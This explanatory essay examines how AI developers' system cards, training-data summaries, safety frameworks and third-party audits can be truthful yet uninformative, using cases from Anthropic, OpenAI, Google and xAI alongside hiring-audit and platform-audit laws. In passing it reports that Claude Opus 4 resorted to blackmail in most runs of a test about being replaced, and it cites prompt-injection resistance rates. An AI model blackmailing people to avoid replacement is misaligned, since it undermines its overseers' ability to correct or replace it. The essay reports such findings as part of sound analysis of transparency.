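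Simula stresses that this is not peculiar to Anthropic, and found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

### Results that outsiders cannot check

A specialist who read all 319 pages still could not confirm everything in them. Simula found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because Anthropic used internal testing software, its own evaluation methods, large amounts of computing power, or settings that the public version of the model does not offer.

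Independent testers had related problems. As *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains, they could not evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public. Fable 5's safeguards sometimes passed questions to the older Opus 4.8, and testers using Anthropic's coding tool had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. Before the release, Anthropic gave access to some outside organisations that it chose itself, including the British institute and the evaluator METR.

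Anthropic's rivals have similar habits. Simula judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its model compared with others and about contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes a test's questions, inflating its score. But Simula also noted that Anthropic had stopped reporting some contamination details it used to give.

Simula also objected to a safeguard that made Fable 5 worse at certain advanced tasks without telling the user. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping others build powerful AI models, and it had written in the card that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Although that passage was deep in a technical document, someone quoted it on the forum Hacker News, in a thread titled *System Card*, 52 minutes after the link to the card appeared there. Two days after the release, Anthropic replaced the safeguard with one that switches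 to an Opus model. The current executive summary still leaves out this type of safeguard.

### Seven pages out of 244

Anthropic held back its previous large model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, found seven pages on this skill in the model's 244-page system card. Those pages did not state how many previously unknown flaws the model had found, how severe they were or how many software makers had confirmed them. The claim that it had found "thousands" appeared only in Anthropic's launch material.

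The same pages show how much placement matters. Anthropic gave the model fifty groups of Firefox crashes that an older model had discovered, and it produced a full working attack in 72.4% of attempts. On the next page, Anthropic reported that the rate fell to 4.4% without the two flaws that were easiest to exploit. A reader who stops after the first figure will think the model's skill is much broader than it was in this test.

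Page count is a crude measure of evidence, since one table of confirmed flaws would have been worth more than fifty pages of description. Anthropic could not safely publish details of flaws that software makers had yet to fix, but that does not explain why it left out the total, which it advertised elsewhere. The evidence does not support flyingpenguin's further claim that the model's abilities were mostly marketing. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but was less sure of the practical gain in finding them.

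The blogger's most damaging figure, 4.4%, came from the card itself. Two months later, he also worked through the Fable 5 card, which *Anthropic Fable* calls bloated but more consistent than its predecessor.

### Why a short card may be worse

Developers have disclosed much in long cards that they might have preferred to keep quiet. In the 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the model resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of one test, in which it learned that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having a secret affair. No American state required such a report at the time. Willison highlighted the finding for his readers, and it made headlines.

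Willison found another result in the same card that is harder to dismiss as publicity than frightening stories, which can make a model sound powerful. Without extra safeguards, Opus 4 stopped 71% of prompt-injection attacks, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped 74%. With safeguards, the figures were 89% and 88%. Anthropic disclosed the small safety regression without safeguards in a table that put the two models side by side.

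Developers can also put bad news near the front of a long document. On the second page of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it now considered the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low", citing a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests. A reader can learn within a minute that Anthropic's risk estimate rose.

Specialists read these documents, though not every word. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong begins coverage of each major model with its system card. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the reviewer decided to "gloss over the things that did not much change", and in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* again focused on the changes, because the cards had become so frequent. This is a sensible way to save time, but a result that gets a little worse with each release may never look like a change worth covering.

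Short model cards give readers less information. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available as a "preview" in March 2025 and published a six-page card three weeks later, as Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and said it lacked key safety results, such as how the model responded to attempts to get instructions for biological weapons. He could not tell whether Google had yet to finish its tests or was withholding the results.

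Google denied that it had broken its commitments and promised a fuller report with the final version. OpenAI said it published no safety report on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", but it also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had shown some risks. Without a report on GPT-4.1, even an expert reader could not have told Kahn and Nolan whether it was riskier than GPT-4o.

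A 319-page card is better for a specialist than a six-page one. The extra pages are less useful than they seem to a bank officer who has only ten minutes, because she depends on the developer's executive summary or on a specialist who has read the rest.

Anthropic's executive summary omits the British tests, which affects what she learns whatever the reason, but the omission does not prove that Anthropic wanted to hide them. Anyone who condenses 300 pages into 800 words must drop most of the findings, and Anthropic did print this one under a heading that names the institute. Long documents also contain mistakes that benefit nobody. For sixteen days, the executive summary of the Fable 5 card gave the alignment risk as "low", while the chapter on the subject gave it as "very low". On June 25, Anthropic corrected the error, which had made its model look more dangerous.

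## Vague wording and untraceable revisions

A bank's compliance officer would immediately understand the sentence "our model shows strong safety performance in biology" but learn almost nothing from it. A specialist with enough time can often recover the facts from a complex document, but can't recover a number the developer never published, and can only ask why the developer chose such loose wording.

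### Tenth place and the "top 10"

A college that ranks tenth will probably call itself a "top 10" college, a description that also fits the nine above it. In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) studied this kind of truthful vagueness with 158 people in a Munich laboratory. In each of fifteen rounds, a sender saw a secret whole number from 0 to 5 and a reader tried to guess it. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and readers earned more when it was accurate.

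Eighty of the participants played with flexible language, in which the sender could stay silent or give any range that contained the number. A sender with a 2 could send "2 to 5". The other 78 played with precise language, in which the sender had to give the exact number or stay silent.

A sceptical reader who sees "2 to 5" assumes the worst and guesses 2, while a naive reader guesses the midpoint, 3.5. With flexible language, senders therefore do best by giving a range from the true number up to 5, which raises naive readers' guesses without lowering sceptical readers' guesses. With precise language, they can fool readers only by staying silent. The table shows what the theory predicts if 43% of readers are naive, about the share in the experiment.

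| Secret number | Flexible message | Naive guess | Sceptical guess | Precise message | Naive guess | Sceptical guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Silence | 2.5 | 0 | Silence | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 1 | Silence | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 to 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 to 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Precise language cuts the average error of naive readers from 1.25 to 0.67. The average error of sceptical readers rises from zero to 0.17, because they can no longer tell a 0 from a 1. Over all readers, the average error falls from 0.54 to 0.38. Deversi and colleagues prove that precise language is better in their model whatever the share of naive readers.

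Most senders behaved much as the theory predicts. Readers' guesses after a vague message clustered at the bottom of the range and at its exact middle, which suggests there really were two kinds of reader. Every reader understood exact numbers. Precise language clearly reduced naive readers' errors. It also reduced errors overall, but that reduction was statistically significant only when Deversi and colleagues excluded the 30% of rounds in which senders had not followed their best strategy. A few odd choices had a large effect on the overall result. In eleven rounds with precise language, a sender with a 5 stayed silent and gave up the best possible result.

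Readers in *Complex Disclosure* guessed too high partly because they trusted their own arithmetic. Interpreting a range takes no arithmetic, so a reader who guesses the middle has just failed to ask why the sender chose that range. This mistake seems easier to correct. Readers did become more sceptical over the fifteen rounds, though they had the advantage of learning the true number after each one.

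Senders disclosed something 75% of the time when they were allowed flexible language, but only 52% of the time when they had to be precise. A mandate can make disclosing an item compulsory, so requiring precision should work better in a mandate than it did in this game, where senders could stay silent.

### Words that commit a company to nothing

Outside the laboratory, companies usually create vagueness with words, not ranges. The legal scholar Joel Reidenberg and colleagues developed a way to score this vagueness in *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (2016). They sorted vague terms into conditions ("as needed"), generalisations ("typically"), words of possibility ("may") and loose quantities ("some"). A policy stating that a website "may share certain information as necessary" uses three of the four types, and a visitor can't tell from it whether the website shares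 anything.

Reidenberg and colleagues used software to score how vague policies from several industries were, and compared them with notices written under stricter rules. The notices that American financial firms write on a government form were less vague, which suggests that regulation helped. But this kind of scoring depends on a list of words, so it would miss a term such as "billions", which looks like a number but can give the reader almost no information.

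### Twelve questions about training data

California's AB 2013, a separate law from SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law covers systems that the public has been able to use since January 2022, and it has no threshold for revenue or computing power. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists twelve items that the summary must cover:

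- where the data came from: its sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it includes material under copyright, trademark or patent
- what it contains: the number of data points, their types, and whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information (facts about groups of consumers, without their identities)
- how the developer used it: how the data serves the system's purpose, how the developer cleaned or changed it, and whether it used synthetic data
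- when: the period of collection and the date of first use

These questions are fairly specific, but the legislature did not define "high-level summary". By mid-January, neither the Attorney General nor anyone else had issued official guidance on how much detail is enough. The law also has no penalty clause of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the state to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

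OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first to publish. OpenAI wrote a short summary that touches on all twelve items, while Anthropic answered them one by one at greater length. Goodwin notes that neither company identified any dataset.

The law requires companies to disclose "the sources or owners of the datasets". Anthropic and OpenAI both answered with categories: public information, data from third parties, data from users or human evaluators, and synthetic data. Anthropic added that it collects public web pages with a general-purpose crawler, but OpenAI did not explain how it collects them. An illustrator cannot tell from these answers whether either company used her website.

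Developers are allowed to give the number of data points in their datasets as "general ranges". Anthropic wrote that its datasets comprise "billions of tokens of text data, images, and multimedia content". (A token is a short piece of text, often less than a word.) Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. If Anthropic used a similar amount, "billions" is literally true, but a reader who takes it to mean less than a trillion will underestimate the amount by a factor of at least fifteen. A range such as "between 10 and 100 trillion" would have been just as short and far more informative.

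**Consumer information.** The law requires developers to disclose whether the data includes aggregate consumer information, which they could answer with "yes" or "no." OpenAI and Anthropic both answered that it may. Anthropic wrote that the data may include such information "to the extent such information is present" in web content or acquired datasets, which would be true of any dataset. It also wrote that it does not use this information to identify or target individuals, which is a real commitment but does not establish whether the data includes it.

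### A disclosure that anyone could have written

Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic's disclosure fails the spirit of the law and probably its letter. Anthropic referred readers to each model's system card for the data collection period, but Johnston found no such period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then its latest public model. He couldn't find the dates of first use in either document.

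Anthropic's disclosure also seems to omit some sources. In 2024 the company hired someone to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning. The disclosure mentions web crawling and commercial deals with third parties, but it isn't clear that Anthropic's own scanning project fits either category. Anthropic also did not mention the pirated book collections revealed in a lawsuit that it agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. It wrote only that its data "may include" material covered by others' rights.

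Johnston suspects that Anthropic had its own chatbot, Claude, write the document. An AI-text detector rated it as entirely machine-written, and the file's title still began with "[DRAFT]". The document's contents matter more than how Anthropic wrote it. Johnston also asked Claude to draft a disclosure for an imaginary AI company, giving it the text of the law and telling it to assume ordinary industry practice and be as vague as possible. The drafts resembled Anthropic's document and shared some phrases with it. This is a rough but useful test of vagueness, because readers can't learn much about a company from a disclosure that someone who knows nothing about the company could have written.

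Johnston still thinks that Anthropic's disclosure may be the best among its peers, since it is the longest and in many respects the most detailed. He found OpenAI's and xAI's similarly vague, though apparently written by people. Anthropic's additional answers gave him more to criticise, which gives companies an incentive to write less.

Readers of these documents are in a worse position than the readers in Munich. Someone who sees "top 10" can guess that the college ranks near the bottom of that range, because every college wants to look good. But a developer that writes "publicly available data" might be hiding pirated books, a choice of sources that rivals would copy, or nothing, and even a sceptical reader doesn't know which to assume.

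### When is a trade secret a good reason?

Developers have a serious argument for vagueness. They spend heavily on finding, choosing and cleaning data, and Goodwin calls the result the "secret recipe" of their models. A rival that saw the full list could copy the choices without paying for the experiments behind them. The term "high-level" suggests the legislature accepted some of this argument.

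The law protects trade secrets largely so that companies can earn back what they invest. A reasonable test for each of the twelve items is therefore whether a competitor could save money by knowing the answer. A list of purchased datasets, with each one's share of the final mixture, would probably save a competitor money. It is hard to see how a competitor would profit from learning that the data includes aggregate consumer information, or that the number of tokens is between 10 and 100 trillion.

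Secrecy claims deserve more suspicion when disclosure would also embarrass the developer or help someone sue it. A company that trained on pirated books has both a legal and a commercial motive for writing "publicly available data." Outsiders can't separate the two motives because only the company knows what the data contains. An official who saw the full list in confidence could separate them without revealing anything to rivals. AB 2013 doesn't provide for confidential review, so developers either publish the information or keep it to themselves.

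Sokhansanj calls SB 53's redaction clause a "safety valve" and notes that AB 2013 has none. Developers who want to protect a secret under AB 2013 therefore have a reason to answer vaguely. This is worse for readers than a redaction, which at least shows that the developer withheld something. Readers can't tell whether a vague answer hides a valuable secret, a damaging fact or the company's failure to look into the question.

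### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's xAI sued California over AB 2013 on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague for a company to know what it must disclose. In its request for an injunction, xAI said the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it trains its models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

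On March 5, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that he found the company's trade secret claim too abstract. A company apparently has to be fairly specific about its secrets if it wants a court to protect them.

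The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

The vague answers from xAI's rivals could help California win. Sokhansanj points out that if the Attorney General accepts what OpenAI and Anthropic published, xAI can hardly argue that compliance means giving away secrets. xAI would have to show that its own disclosure would be different. But the state would be defending the law on the ground that developers can obey it without revealing much. If California asked for more detail, xAI's claim would become stronger, especially for models xAI released before the law existed.

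### GPT-5.3-Codex and a rule with two readings

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so vague wording in a framework can decide whether a company has broken the law. This question came up on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its frontier AI framework, the Preparedness Framework.

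The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken that framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group reads the framework as requiring special safeguards for any model with High cyber capability. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

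OpenAI had addressed the point in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that such safeguards were required for any internal use of a High-cyber model. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI promised to clarify this in future versions and told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

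| | If High cyber capability is enough | If the model also needs long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | OpenAI's own "High" classification | "High", plus evidence of autonomy |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI needed the safeguards | OpenAI needed them only if the model was autonomous enough |
| Can an outsider check? | Yes, from the system card | Hardly, because OpenAI had no settled test |

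OpenAI's reading makes the question depend on long-range autonomy, which nobody could measure well. In the same system card, OpenAI wrote that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for this ability and had relied on substitutes, such as a public test of how well models work at a computer's command line. A spokesperson said that neither these tests nor the judgement of internal experts had shown such autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the autonomy was absent, since an older and weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently.

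OpenAI also handled the two uncertainties differently. It had no definitive proof that the model reached the High level for cybersecurity but treated it as High because it "cannot rule out the possibility". For autonomy, it relied on having seen no evidence. Both positions may be defensible, but if OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards.

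Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". A court would first have to decide whether it is. If the court found the wording ambiguous, OpenAI could also invoke SB 53's exemption for statements made in good faith. In February, the Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

OpenAI published its interpretation, along with an account of what it could not yet measure, and critics used both against the company. But it put the note near the end of one model's system card. The framework itself still had the old wording, with no sign that OpenAI read it more narrowly.

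### Changes that developers did not announce

A developer can also change the wording itself. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the published safety frameworks of twelve developers and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. He then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of each change.

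Suppose a developer drops a promise to test its models every six months. If it writes in its changelog that its testing rules are now looser, Zhu counts the change as announced. If it writes only that it "updated its testing rules", he counts the change as partly announced, because readers can't tell whether the rules became looser or stricter. If it doesn't mention testing, he counts the change as silent. Zhu's strict rate includes both partly announced and silent changes, and his lenient rate includes only silent ones.

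Zhu counted only material changes, meaning those that affect what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose or what follows from a result. Eight of the twelve pairs came with some account of the revision, and xAI had published none for the other four. Across those eight pairs, developers failed to announce 64% of material changes by the strict standard and 30% by the lenient one.

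| Type of change | Number | Silent or only partly announced |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved to another document | 187 | 130 (70%) |
| Strengthened | 54 | 28 (52%) |
| Newly added | 151 | 94 (62%) |
| All | 392 | 252 (64%) |

Almost half of the 252 changes in the headline figure were additions or improvements, which a developer has little reason to hide. The 130 weakened, removed or relocated commitments, about a third of all the changes, are more worrying. In seven of the eight pairs, developers were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. The exception was Anthropic's first revision.

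Some of the changes made a commitment vaguer. Google DeepMind once defined a dangerous level of AI research ability partly by whether a model could speed up progress substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels in a later version, which replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". An outsider could have tried to measure a doubling, but the later wording gives no number, so DeepMind decides what counts as substantial.

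OpenAI once published a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version of the document kept only an optional clause on outside testing, and its twelve-item changelog omitted the change. Zhu also found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file without changing its version number, although only two of those replacements contained a material change.

Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines, which are copies with every edit marked. Zhu examined one and found that it showed all five material changes, while the two accompanying prose accounts omitted two. But Anthropic didn't publish a redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It explained at length why it had loosened some commitments, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were unannounced or only partly announced. For example, it never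 mentioned dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

### How far to trust the figures

The coding is the study's weakest part. Zhu did the first pass with help from Claude, Anthropic's model, and reviewed the disputed cases himself. All the independent checks also came from Claude models, so no second person has tested his judgement. Agreement among the models was good on whether a change was material but much lower on whether the developer had announced it, where the score of about 0.6 fell below the usual minimum of 0.667. Most of these disagreements were about the line between "announced" and "partly announced", so the strict rate is less certain than it looks.

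The result also depends on what counts as one change. If a developer rewrites a section with five commitments and describes the rewrite in one general sentence, Zhu may record several unannounced changes where another researcher would see one. When he counted by section instead, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has measured the same thing for, say, bank policies or drug-safety plans, so these rates have no baseline.

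None of this shows that anyone meant to hide the changes. People who write a changelog probably describe the changes they set out to make and overlook the rest. Zhu points out that this would explain why so much goes unmentioned, but not why weakened commitments go unmentioned more often. An organisation that likes to talk about its new promises would also produce that pattern, even if it had no plan to deceive.

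### Investors who missed the edits

Readers with money at stake can miss changes even when both versions are public. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared American companies' regular reports with their earlier ones. Most companies reuse much of last year's text, so an edit often means that something has happened. Companies that changed their reports more later had lower profits and more bankruptcies.

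Share prices barely moved when the changed reports came out, but fell months later when the bad news became more obvious. An investor who bet against the companies that changed their text and bought the ones that didn't would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard measures of risk can explain. That figure is the highest return among several versions of the strategy and ignores trading costs, but it suggests that professional investors were not comparing this year's report with last year's.

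Readers of AI frameworks have less to gain from comparing versions than readers of public companies' reports do, and sometimes they can't compare them at all. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework with a list of changes for four versions, but it has withdrawn the first three texts, so nobody outside the company can check the list against them. By contrast, public companies' old reports stay in a government archive.

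### What a change log would solve

SB 53 already requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Signatories of the European Code must include a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that both rules require the wrong thing, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without identifying what it revised. In his small sample, the strict rate was 60% for revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for those after.

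He proposes that developers list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. For DeepMind's threshold, the entry might read "Removed the example of a doubling and the 2020–2024 baseline; weaker." A journalist could understand that in seconds, and a regulator could ask about it. Software can already mark every edit if both texts are available, so the law should also require developers to keep old versions online. Software is less reliable at picking out the few edits that matter among hundreds, which the developer is well placed to do.

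The developer also has a reason to describe its own changes badly. It could call a weaker promise "clarified", as DeepMind called its thresholds "sharpened". But a false label in a list of specific changes is much easier to challenge than a general blog post, because anyone can compare the old sentence with the new one.

The same idea would suit system cards, which Zhu left out of his study. If each card listed every safety regression, the bank's officer would not have to compare two cards to find the regressions before an upgrade.

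A change log can't make vague wording precise. If a developer replaces "appropriate safeguards" with "suitable safeguards", a perfect log will record the edit, but readers will learn nothing from it. A log would not have prevented the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex either, because OpenAI had not edited the sentence in question. For a log to help in that case, developers would have to record new interpretations of their rules as well as new wording, and do so before relying on them for a release.

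## What an audit report can leave unclear

When a developer calls a weakened promise "clarified", it is describing its own work. In an audit, an outsider describes that work instead, but the company usually picks and pays the auditor, and often influences what the auditor examines and what the public can read. Any of these forms of control can lead to a report that is accurate but gives readers very little information.

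### Who hires the auditor, and for which tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use software to screen applicants to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell applicants about the software at least ten business days in advance. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on the city's draft rules by the research institute Data & Society, describes the law as one of the first in the world to mandate an independent bias audit of algorithmic systems.

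The employer or the software's vendor hires the auditor. The rules under City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bar people from auditing a tool if they helped to build, sell or use it, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to prefer whichever permitted method suits the client.

The employer also decides whether the law applies to it, and doesn't have to tell anyone how it reached that decision. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, software does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives equal weight to a software score and an interview therefore needs no audit, but it would need one if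 it raised the score's weight to 51%.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often.

If a tool passes 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women to the next stage, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and an employer may keep using a tool whatever the audit finds.

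Many tools give each applicant a score instead of selecting anyone. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This measure can miss differences within the range of scores that the employer uses to choose candidates. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. The employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 160 of them are men. Men then have a 16% chance of an interview and women have a 4% chance, a ratio of 0.25. The published ratio is correct, but it doesn't measure an applicant's chance of getting an interview.

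The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but it does not have to cover age or disability. The auditor may also leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, although the summary must still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. The audit does not have to show that the tool picks good employees.

### How pooled data can hide a disparity

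An employer may rely on an audit that combines its data with other employers' data if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. This helps small employers, which may have too few applicants for reliable figures. Combining the data can also hide a problem at one employer, as in this invented example of two employers using the same tool.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
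|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 240 of 600 (40%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 100 of 200 (50%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 340 of 800 (42.5%) | 340 of 800 (42.5%) | 1.00 |

At Employer A, women are half as likely as men to be selected. Employer B selects men and women at equal rates, but it selects a larger share of its applicants and most of them are women, so adding its data raises women's pooled selection rate more than men's. Employer A can comply with the law by publishing the pooled results in the bottom row. The summary has to explain where the data came from, so a careful reader could learn that the auditor pooled it, but she couldn't recover Employer A's own results in the first row. The auditor could solve this by publishing a separate row for each employer, without naming the others.

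The choice of period can have a similar effect. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses Local Law 144 as a case study of AI auditing, notes that an audit may exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as the summary discloses the exclusion. The rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors have found the required data difficult to work with. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected published audits and built software to produce new ones. The problems they list include the reliability of the data, the groups the law covers and the impact ratio itself.

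### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues studied how the law worked in its first months. They had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites as job applicants would. The students found bias audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may have used no such software, and others may have used it but decided that it didn't outweigh their other criteria. Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer was required to publish one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because finding no audit is not evidence of a violation.

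Nearly all the audits that researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools could have been mostly fair, but employers with worse figures may have dropped the tool, reconsidered whether the law applied to them or published nothing. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about the typical tool. Unraveling, in which readers take silence as a sign of bad results, can't work when silence has so many innocent explanations.

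The city's enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, also had trouble distinguishing them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of its work. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency struggled most when employers neither disclosed that they used AI nor posted an audit. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the agency handled complaints.

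Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better inspections would help, but inspectors still have to find out which employers the law covers. *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026) puts the penalty for a first violation at $500, which is probably less than most audits cost. A simple addition would be to require every large employer to state on its careers page whether it uses a tool that the law covers. An employer that wanted to hide its tool would then have to lie instead of staying silent.

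### Verdicts on Europe's largest platforms

A New York auditor calculates ratios and doesn't have to judge whether they are acceptable, but auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act must reach a verdict. The act requires a yearly independent audit of every online platform and search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each of the company's legal duties, the auditor must conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the overall opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't.

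A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that failed one minor duty gets the same overall opinion as one that failed twenty. Readers have to compare the individual conclusions to tell the two apart.

Auditors' conclusions are also hard to compare, because two auditors can both write "positive" after applying quite different tests. Some duties are concrete, such as publishing a contact address. Others require judgement, above all the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to elections, public health or fundamental rights. The Act doesn't define how much reduction is enough, so an auditor needs some benchmark and may start from the one the platform uses to monitor itself.

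The first audit reports came out in late 2024. In some of them, auditors reached no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, so the reports were least informative about the duties where compliance was most in doubt. *Doing Audits Right?* (Marie-Therese Sekwenz and colleagues, 2025) examines how platforms tested and sampled content for their first risk assessments. It argues that audits of these risks should sample actual content and combine legal with empirical analysis. An auditor who only checks that a platform has a procedure for removing illegal posts can't tell how many such posts remain.

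Platforms may remove confidential information from the published reports, but they must send the full versions to the Commission and a national regulator. Officials can therefore check whether a platform removed a business secret or something that was merely embarrassing.

### "Auditors or evaluators"

Until Illinois's audits begin in 2028, the nearest equivalent for American AI companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as partnering with "independent external auditors or evaluators". An auditor checks whether a company did what it promised, while an evaluator investigates what a model can do or how dangerous it is. Under that wording, a company could keep its pledge by hiring an evaluator who never compares its conduct with its frontier AI framework.

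*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply.

Auditors also need claims they can check. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR but was writing in a personal capacity, would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence. If she is right, an auditor could truthfully confirm that a developer complied with its framework even if the developer had promised almost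 nothing in it.

An evaluation can also be too narrow. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do serious damage inside the company months earlier, and that safety also depends on how the company monitors it. An evaluator that tests only the finished model may describe it accurately but miss earlier damage and poor monitoring. Some evaluators have examined more than the finished model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI. The developers also decided which of that information METR could publish.

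### METR's report on Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff "employee-like access", with company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of its own risk teams. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

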